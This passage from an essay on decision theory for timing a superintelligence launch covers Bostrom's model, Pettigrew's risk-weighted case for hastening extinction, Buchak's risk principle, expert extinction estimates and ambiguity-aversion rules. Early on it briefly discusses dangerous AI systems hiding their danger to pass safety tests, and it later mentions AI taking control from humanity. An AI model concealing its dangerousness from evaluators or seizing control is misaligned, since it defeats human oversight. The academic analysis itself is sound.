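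Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the system is ready and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they bring the launch forward by about two years and raise that risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner launches sooner when a system turns out to be fairly safe. The gains in expected utility are small, at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

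They could be smaller still if a dangerous system can hide that it is dangerous. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical response to the paper, points to growing evidence that current AI systems are beginning to develop the awareness of their situation needed to do this. If the system with an 80% risk behaves well enough under test to pass 90% of the time, one pass lowers the average risk only from 42.5% to about 41.5%.

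### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists have long studied irreversible choices of this kind. Building a dam that floods a valley destroys the valley for good, while waiting a year leaves both options open. Even if the dam's benefits slightly exceed its costs on present evidence, it may be better to wait and learn more. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open.

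Learning has this value only if it could change the decision. Suppose a free and perfect test would reveal whether a system has a 5% or an 80% risk. A person with the 90% cutoff of the common bet would launch in either case, so the test is worth nothing to her. A more cautious person, for whom success is worth only 1.5, has a cutoff of 33%. Without the test, she would keep the status quo, worth 1. With it, she could launch the safer system, which she would otherwise have turned down, and still refuse the riskier one, which raises her expected utility to 1.21.

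People can learn some things about AI only by using it. One drawback of pausing, according to Bostrom, is that people would get less experience of living with weaker AI. People may therefore learn more if a company releases systems in small steps than if it waits, as long as the company can actually reverse each step.

Unlike with the dam, waiting to launch superintelligence is also irreversible for the people who die before the launch. How much this matters depends on whether those deaths count or only humanity's survival does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs AI risk against ordinary deaths, whereas *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs it against other extinction risks. Suppose those other risks total 0.1% a year and only humanity's survival matters. Replacing the 2.5% death rate in the earlier example with 0.1% extends the wait from three years to more than 18, by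 which time the AI risk is about 0.5%.

### Future people and what people want

Most of the criticism concerns the choice to count only existing people. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement of this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", which lets him publish a case for haste without having to defend it. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for studying this perspective first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may come too late. Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the online discussion that he wouldn't argue the perspective is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He added that he had worked out in earlier papers what follows if future people count, and that governments do far more for existing citizens than for distant generations.

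It is legitimate to study one moral view at a time, but the model's results change quickly if we also give weight to future generations. One reader recalculated the case in which the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. Existing people maximize their life expectancy by waiting eight months. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. They would still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

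Existing people may want this for their own reasons. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion, objected that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had already concluded that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young want an early one for their grandparents' sake. He replied to Kulveit that superintelligence could help people understand the world, but left their wish for humanity's survival to an analysis of existential risk.

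That last preference matters most, and people disagree about how strong it is. Häggström thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Another participant cited a study in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Low birth rates and modest spending on the distant future also suggest that this concern has limits. But it doesn't need to be very strong to lengthen the wait by a decade.

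### Who gets the extra years

Bostrom said in the discussion that he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", and a larger number would change the cutoff little. His assumption that everyone gets the extra years matters more. If only a tenth of people got them, and the rest lived as long as they do now, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 77%. If one person in a hundred got them, the cutoff would be 25%.

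He also counts failure as no worse than immediate death. Some readers worried that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else. The medicine that could prolong good lives could also prolong miserable ones. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years that were each as bad as a normal year is good, the cutoff would be 49%.

Even if Bostrom's assumptions are right, the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to risk her own life, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including the young people who would do better to wait. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. That is true, but it leaves open who may make it. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban. If 60% agreed, more than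 three billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted.

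## Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction: risk-weighted expected utility

People who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is can still disagree about which risks to take, and anyone who chooses for all of them has to settle on one attitude to risk. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues that a cautious attitude can imply that someone who wants to do the most good for the long-run future should donate to speed up human extinction. He offers this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make humanity's future long and good. He doesn't mean it as advice, and he ends by saying that he doesn't know what to conclude.

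### From the worst outcome to the best

Pettigrew relies on risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's alternative to standard expected utility. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains it with a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The usual sum gives an expected utility of 4. Another way to reach 4 is to start with the worst outcome, 2, and add each possible improvement weighted by its probability. There is an 80% chance of getting at least 1 more and a 40% chance of getting a further 3, so the trip is worth 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

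Buchak changes only the weights in this second sum. A risk function, r, turns the probability of doing at least so well into a decision weight. If r(q) = q², the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and the 40% chance a weight of 0.16, so the trip is worth only 3.12. For outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, the formula is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

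The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it can never fall as the probability q rises. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. A function like r(q) = q² makes a person risk-averse, because less likely improvements lose a larger share of their weight.

Now suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while painless extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected utility of +20, but with r(q) = q², its risk-weighted expected utility is −100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28. Extinction therefore ranks higher, even though the future is more likely to be good than bad.

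This kind of caution differs from letting each extra dollar or year of life count for less. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys her two-hundredth new species as much as her first. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has equal chances of seeing 100 or none. She would see more on average at the second, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Diminishing utility can't explain her choice, because every new species gives her the same pleasure, but a risk function can if r(0.5) is below 0.49.

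The Allais choices are harder to explain away than Sheila's, which a sceptic could take to show that she doesn't really value 100 birds so highly. Expected utility theory can't fit both Allais choices, whatever utilities the money prizes have, but Buchak's rule can. If utility is proportional to money and r(q) = q^1.2, the sure $2,400 beats the first gamble, which scores 2,398. In the second choice, 33 tickets for $2,500 score 661 and 34 tickets for $2,400 score 658, so the rule favours the larger prize.

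### The common bet with a risk function

In the common bet, extinction is the worst outcome and is worth 0, so going ahead scores r(1 − p) × 10. With r(q) = q², going ahead beats the status quo if (1 − p)² × 10 > 1, so risk aversion lowers the cutoff for p from 90% to 68%. Taking the square root of each payoff in the first section gave the same cutoff, although the reason for caution was different.

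Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, suggests very tentatively that a reasonable person can be risk-averse enough to care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more risk-averse than that. This ratio makes r(0.5) one sixth, which corresponds to r(q) = q^2.58. The table shows the cutoffs for several risk functions.

| Value of success | r(q) = q | r(q) = q^1.5 | r(q) = q² | r(q) = q^2.58 |
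|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 24% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Even someone near Buchak's limit would accept a 59% risk of killing everyone in the common bet. If success is worth V and the risk function is r(q) = q^k, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (1/V)^(1/k), which approaches 100% as V grows. Risk-weighted expected utility therefore remains fanatical unless utility has a ceiling or the risk function gives small chances no weight.

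### Pettigrew's two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. He measures utility in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The two long futures last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time.

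| Outcome | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling future | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the other charity raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes adjust in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. Saving 100 young children from a fatal disease would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life, so a donor who maximises expected utility should choose the Happy Future Fund.

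With r(q) = q^1.5, the order reverses, putting the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. This function represents only moderate risk aversion, enough for Sheila to take 36 birds for certain over an even chance of 100. The order reverses because the function gives the best outcome less weight than its probability and the worst outcome more. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its 1-in-100,000 chance gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future gets a weight of about 1 in 7 million, nearly five times as much. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so by this donor's weights it does more harm than good.

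Pettigrew's result holds whatever the probability of extinction, and it also holds under some changes in values. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future three times as good, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5 but not at 1.6. The probability of the miserable future matters much more. If it were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice for anyone within Buchak's limit. No evidence about the next billion years could distinguish between those two figures, so the model can show only that risk aversion might favour extinction.

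### Choosing for other people

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by imagining eight hikers roped together on a mountain. If the leader climbs on, they may reach the summit, or she may fall and pull the others down with her. All eight agree about how likely a fall is and how bad it would be. Five would still take the risk and three wouldn't, and the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when a choice could harm people, the views of the more cautious should get extra weight.

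Buchak defends a stronger version, the Risk Principle. When we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude a reasonable person could have. She compares this to a carpool driver whose seatbelts are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Buchak admits that she can't explain why caution should be the default.

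Buchak applies the principle to climate policy. In her example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% risk of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and are otherwise worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the risk to 1% but gives up the 500. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. But with r(q) = q^2.5, the risk-weighted expected utility is about −764 for unrestricted emissions and −248 for limited emissions. Since we don't know how much risk future people would accept, she concludes that we should limit emissions.

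Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle goes too far, because it would forbid a risk that only one person in a million would refuse. He would instead average the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious. Studies suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true. Choosing by this average might therefore mean giving to the Quiet End Foundation, even if the donor herself likes taking risks.

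Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's risk attitudes, except when we act as their legal or elected representatives. On Buchak's view, a person's risk attitude is her judgement about how to pursue her goals, and it doesn't determine what is good for her. They also explain the hikers example more simply, by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general. Such a duty would also rule out most ways of hastening extinction.

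Another difficulty is that our choices can affect how cautious future people are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the risk-averse child's attitude favours the safe option and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

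Pettigrew's partial answer is that if every population that might exist would be cautious on the whole, we should be cautious too. But populations could be cautious to different degrees, and his answer doesn't solve the puzzle in that case.

### Respect for people and concern for totals

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that the reasons for respecting people's risk attitudes don't support using those attitudes the way Pettigrew does. An example from *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to a draft of this argument, shows the problem. One policy gives Asa and Bea 2 units of utility each. Another tosses a coin and gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. With the risk function r(q) = q², the coin toss is worth 1.25 to each, so both prefer the sure 2. But the coin toss always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so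 anyone who cares only about the total will choose it, whatever risk function they use.

Mogensen thinks respect for Asa and Bea requires us to work out what each policy is worth to each of them, given their own attitudes to risk, before combining the results. The longtermists Pettigrew wants to challenge can't do this, because they judge actions only by the total value of their outcomes.

Pettigrew replies that he has to justify his risk function to Asa and Bea, but not his final choice. They are each thinking about their own utility, while he is trying to maximise the total. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because in this case every risk function leads to the coin toss. Telling Asa and Bea that he used their risk function would hardly reassure them, since their caution made no difference to his choice.

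Mogensen's method doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist. A person who is never born has no level of wellbeing in that outcome, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to her. One fix is to calculate what each possible population's prospects are worth to its members, then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen shows that this can lower an option's score from 6.67 to 4.56 just because one more person gets a life worth living.

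This leaves the risk attitudes of future people with little bearing on whether humanity should survive, but it doesn't affect those of people already alive. In the common bet, living people all prosper or die together, so if they share a risk function, it makes no difference whether we apply it to each person's prospects or to the total. A developer can therefore respect their caution without deciding what we owe to people who may never exist.

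### Reducing misery without extinction

Even a very risk-averse person has better options than giving to the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, but one makes good futures more likely and the other makes extinction more likely, the first is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. Pettigrew found that when the charities also try to improve the future, their ranking can depend on how risk-averse the donor is.

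Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would be very hard to achieve, since everyone would have to stop having children. The alternatives include war, deliberate climate change and reckless AI development. Any of these could leave people alive in a much worse world, and AI might take control from humanity without killing everyone.

### Objections to the rule itself

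Buchak's rule violates independence, or the sure-thing principle in Savage's version. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will launch a safe AI system and achieve success, worth 10, whatever the government does. If the rival fails, the government will face the common bet with a 75% risk of extinction. A plan to go ahead in that case has a 62.5% chance of success overall and scores 10 × 0.625² = 3.9 with r(q) = q². A plan to keep the status quo scores 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 3.25, so the government plans to go ahead.

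Once the rival fails, going ahead scores 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.6 and the status quo scores 1, so the government abandons its plan. It has learned nothing about its own AI that it hadn't already allowed for. Buchak thinks we should evaluate entire courses of action instead of judging each choice by itself, which would mean keeping to the plan. But then the government accepts a 75% risk of extinction that it would otherwise have refused, because the rival might have succeeded, even though it failed.

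The rule can also make a useful option look harmful. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. With r(q) = q² and utilities of 100 and −100, each planet's future scores −2, slightly worse than extinction. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet's gamble still goes ahead, and the score is −2. Waiting would give humanity a 50% chance of finding a way to prevent that gamble too, which ought to be an improvement, but it lowers the score to −15.5. Buchak has defended people who avoid free information by arguing that it might mislead them, but waiting for a new option doesn't carry that risk.

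How a person describes the outcomes can also matter. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows that the rule can even favour risk in the Allais case when the gambles are described more fully in one natural way. Suppose success in the common bet is really an even chance of 5 or 15. Success still has an expected utility of 10, but with r(q) = q² the cutoff falls from 68% to 63%. Buchak's rule requires outcomes that settle everything the person cares about, and nobody can describe the results of advanced AI that completely.

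Another objection is that risk aversion should disappear over many choices. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a treatment that is equally likely to reduce a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit or increase it by 2. For one patient it scores −0.25 with r(q) = q², so a cautious doctor would refuse. For 100 patients with independent results, the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%, and refusing looks foolish. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational people's attitudes to such longer courses of action guide their choices, and that following Buchak's rule therefore leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing expected utility.

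Buchak accepts that repetition removes much of the disagreement, but replies that attitudes to risk still matter for a single gamble with very large stakes. *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, by Wilkinson, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that these attitudes matter for choices near the end of a person's life, when few other choices will follow. Extinction is an even clearer exception, since no gambles can follow it.

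### Outcomes worse than extinction

Buchak and Pettigrew use the same rule but reach opposite conclusions about extinction. According to Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that a fixed sum is better spent on averting extinction than on improving the health of people alive now, and better spent on their health than on making a wonderful future more likely.

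A version of her later example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, a 10% chance of a triumph worth +100, and otherwise a result worth 0. Lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point adds 1 to expected utility, and so does raising the chance of triumph by one point. With r(q) = q², the first change adds 1.81 to risk-weighted expected utility and the second adds only 0.21. So a risk-averse person spends her money on whatever makes the worst outcome less likely. If the worst outcome is extinction, she tries to prevent it. In Pettigrew's model, the worst outcome is a long miserable future, and extinction is one way to avoid it.

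The common bet changes in the same way. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which going ahead is still better, assuming that lasting misery is possible and has a value of −5.

| Version of the common bet | Expected utility | With r(q) = q² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is worse than extinction | 90% | 68% |
| Half of all failures bring lasting misery instead of extinction | 72% | 45% |
| Failure always means extinction, but the status quo has a 10% chance of lasting misery | 96% | 100% |

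Risk aversion strengthens the case against AI when AI is the source of the misery, but weakens it when the status quo is the source. In the second case, the status quo has an expected utility of 0.4 but a risk-weighted score of −0.14. Extinction scores 0, so a risk-averse person would go ahead with AI even if it were certain to kill everyone.

A real decision could affect the risks of both extinction and lasting misery. AI might help a government make a dictatorship permanent, or help people prevent one. Even safety research could have mixed effects, since Pettigrew's earlier paper suggests that imagining a technology's worst uses could give bad actors a blueprint. To tell which policy is cautious, we need to estimate how each one changes the chance of lasting misery, and there is even less evidence about that than about extinction.

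## Experts who disagree about the probability of extinction: ambiguity aversion

A government needs a probability of extinction to use any of the rules described so far. People who study AI give very different probabilities, partly because they are often answering different questions.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He said he wasn't claiming precision, and he gave no date for the deaths, though he thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

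In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate of more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger's post was a response to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reported an estimate of one in three within ten years from Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

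Other well-known figures aren't estimates of extinction. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment will disrupt normal life within a year, whether through death, enslavement, or collateral damage from wars or bioweapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a 25% estimate of his as the chance of human extinction.

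Survey respondents at least all answer the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of the best-known survey, which 1,321 AI researchers answered in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives 241 AI models' answers to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of AI experts thought in May and June 2026. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* covers an earlier tournament for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

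| Who answered | Question | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same | No date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
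| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | 0.0001% |

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median dates for "full automation of labor" and for machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical human were more than 69 years apart.

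The estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. Similarly, people who expect little from AI are less likely to choose a career in it.

### How to build an estimate from steps

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, break the question down by asking how humanity might survive. There may be technical barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. People may ban the research that would make it so. Extremely powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals. If all four stories fail, AI destroys humanity, so

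probability of doom = (chance that the first story fails) × (chance that the second fails if the first has) × (chance that the third fails if the first two have) × (chance that the fourth fails if the others have)

A person who gives each story a 50% chance of failing gets a probability of doom of about 6%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 66%. Two people can therefore disagree moderately about every story and end up with estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

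The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Suppose we don't know whether we live in an easy world, where each of the four stories has a 10% chance of failing, or a hard world, where each has a 90% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each story on its own has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying those four figures gives a 6% chance that all the stories fail, but the correct answer is 33%, because they tend to fail together. If a ban has already failed, for example, countries are probably racing each other, which also makes careful oversight less likely.

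The estimate also depends on which stories are on the list. Adding a fifth story with an even chance of failing would halve any estimate of the probability of extinction. But the estimate could also be too low, because people could use a fairly weak AI system to design a pandemic that kills everyone, even if AI never becomes extremely powerful. The method helps people find where they disagree, but they have to supply the numbers themselves, and the theory behind the steps might be wrong.

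### What could calibrate the numbers

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that giving a percentage implies expertise that nobody has. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also complains that no data support Hubinger's figure, though she shortens his "next decade" to 2030. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people make up a number because keeping all the considerations in mind is so hard.

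We would learn little about which expert is right by waiting to see what happens. Suppose a government has equal confidence in two advisers, one who puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the government's confidence in the first adviser should fall only from 50% to 47%. Even if the first adviser had put the risk at 50%, the government's confidence in that adviser should fall only to 33%.

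Forecasters can be scored on shorter-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast on tests of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match humans at most work would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, but accuracy on the tests doesn't show that these estimates are accurate too.

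Smaller disasters might provide better evidence. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But forecasters disagreed about what would follow. Some expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity, so an early disaster might lower the risk of a much larger one.

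AI may soon help with forecasting too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on unusual ones. Questions about extinction are extremely unusual. The answers from the 241 language models also aren't independent, since the models learned from much of the same human writing.

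None of this gives a government a good reason to settle on one figure, so it might reasonably estimate the risk as a range and look for a decision rule that can use the range directly.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's examples suggest that people already choose this way. In the simplest, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. As with the three-colour urn in the first section, no single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices.

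A range of probabilities can explain both examples. The three-colour urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who judges a $100 bet by its lowest possible probability of winning values red at $33 and black at nothing, so she bets on red. She values "black or yellow" at $67, because 60 balls are sure to be one or the other, and "red or yellow" at only $33, so she bets on "black or yellow", and both of these preferences are common.

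Ambiguity aversion explains how people choose, but this doesn't show that their choices are reasonable. A critic can say that people avoid an urn with an unknown mix of balls because they fear that whoever filled it rigged it against them. Nobody has rigged the risk of extinction from AI in that way, although a developer with a large financial interest in the estimate may come close.

### Five rules for a range of probabilities

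Suppose the risk in the common bet could be anything from 1% to 95%, with the top of the range representing people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Going ahead is worth 9.9 if the risk is 1% and 0.5 if it is 95%, while the status quo is worth 1. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, helped Gowers organise his thoughts, but he remains too uncertain to defend any particular estimate.

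**Maxmin expected utility** values each option at its lowest expected utility:

value = lowest expected utility under any admissible probability

Here a probability is "admissible" if the decision-maker isn't willing to rule it out. Going ahead gets 0.5 under maxmin, so a government that follows this rule keeps the status quo. Maxmin is one way to state the precautionary principle precisely.

**Alpha-maxmin** takes the best case into account as well. In Buchak's version, alpha (α) is the weight on the best case:

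value = α × highest expected utility + (1 − α) × lowest expected utility

Some other writers use alpha for the weight on the worst case. With equal weights, going ahead is worth 5.2. It remains better than the status quo unless the worst case gets more than about 95% of the weight, so a government would refuse only if it were almost as pessimistic as one that uses maxmin.

**Smooth ambiguity**, which three economists proposed in 2005, uses every probability in the range instead of only the extremes. The person choosing says how plausible each one is, works out the expected utility under each, and applies a curve, φ (phi), that gives extra weight to the bad cases:

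value = (plausibility of estimate 1) × φ(expected utility under estimate 1) + (plausibility of estimate 2) × φ(expected utility under estimate 2) + …

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 95%. If φ is a logarithm, going ahead is as good as a guaranteed value of 2.2. With a more cautious curve, φ(x) = −1/x, it is worth 0.95, just below the status quo. But if the 95% estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, going ahead is worth 8.3 even with the more cautious curve. Someone who uses maxmin would still refuse.

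**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one available. Under a given probability,

regret = expected utility of the best option − expected utility of the chosen option

and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the risk is really 95%, a government that goes ahead gets 0.5 when it could have had 1, a regret of 0.5. If the risk is really 1%, a government that refuses gets 1 when it could have had 9.9, a regret of 8.9. So it should go ahead.

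**Robust satisficing** means looking for an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities. In a simple version, we set an acceptable level and count how much of the range meets it:

score = share of the admissible probabilities at which expected utility is acceptable

If the government will accept 1, the status quo is acceptable at every level of risk and going ahead is acceptable only up to a risk of 90%, so the status quo is preferred. If it wants at least 2, the status quo is never acceptable, and going ahead is acceptable up to a risk of 80%.

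| Rule | Going ahead | Status quo | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.5 | 1 | Status quo |
| Alpha-maxmin, equal weights | 5.2 | 1 | Go ahead |
| Alpha-maxmin, three quarters on the worst case | 2.85 | 1 | Go ahead |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithm | 2.2 | 1 | Go ahead |
| Smooth ambiguity, −1/x | 0.95 | 1 | Status quo |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.5 | 8.9 | Go ahead |
| Robust satisficing, at least 1 | 95% of range | 100% of range | Status quo |
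| Robust satisficing, at least 2 | 84% of range | 0% of range | Go ahead |

Maxmin favours the status quo here only because the range extends above the usual 90% cutoff. If the highest admissible risk were Williams's 70%, going ahead would be worth at least 3, and even the most ambiguity-averse government would accept. So when success is worth 10, ambiguity aversion does less to stop a developer than people might expect. If success is worth only 1.5, a government that uses maxmin would refuse even at Irving's 50%.

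Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can also combine to make a government refuse a gamble that it would accept with either attitude alone. Buchak points out that the two attitudes are independent, and combines them by calculating the risk-weighted expected utility under each probability. Suppose the risk of extinction could be anything from 1% to 70%. A government that is only ambiguity-averse goes ahead, because going ahead is worth at least 3. A government that is only risk-averse, with r(q) = q², and uses the midpoint of the range also goes ahead, which it values at about 4.2. A government with both attitudes refuses, because it values going ahead at 0.9, the risk-weighted expected utility at a 70% risk.

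### Ambiguity on both sides

So far only the risk from AI has been ambiguous, which unfairly favors the status quo. But nobody knows how likely humanity is to survive without advanced AI, or how likely advanced AI is to bring the benefits people hope for. The next table adds these uncertainties to the common bet. As before, successful AI removes the other dangers. Where the benefits are uncertain, surviving AI is worth 10 if the benefits are large and 1 if life stays much as it is.

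| Admissible probabilities | Worst case if we go ahead | Worst case for the status quo | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk 1–95% | 0.5 | 1 | Status quo |
| The same, with a 1–60% risk from other dangers | 0.5 | 0.4 | Go ahead |
| AI risk 1–50% | 5 | 1 | Go ahead |
| The same, with a 5–90% chance of large benefits | 0.7 | 1 | Status quo |
| The same, but large benefits are unlikely only if the AI risk is 1% | 1.4 | 1 | Go ahead |

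The last row differs from the one above because the worst case no longer combines a high risk with a small chance of benefits. That combination may not be very plausible, because an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone could probably also cure many diseases if it behaved well, and a much weaker system may be unable to do much good or much harm. The expert panel's forecasts fit this pattern, since the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

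Both sides of the argument can therefore appeal to ambiguity aversion. People who want to stop AI will emphasise how little we know about controlling it, while people who want to build it will emphasise how little we know about pandemics, wars and hostile governments with their own AI. Ambiguity aversion gives an answer only after somebody has decided which of these possibilities to take seriously, and most of the disagreement is about that decision.

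### Giving to prevent extinction

Ambiguity aversion can even count against work to prevent extinction. Buchak compares a programme that reliably does a small amount of good with one that lowers the chance of a disaster. Suppose the first is certain to add 1 unit of utility. The second lowers the chance of losing 100 units by about one percentage point, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to two, so its expected value is between 0 and 2 units. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and one quarter on the best values the second programme at 0.5 units and chooses the first.

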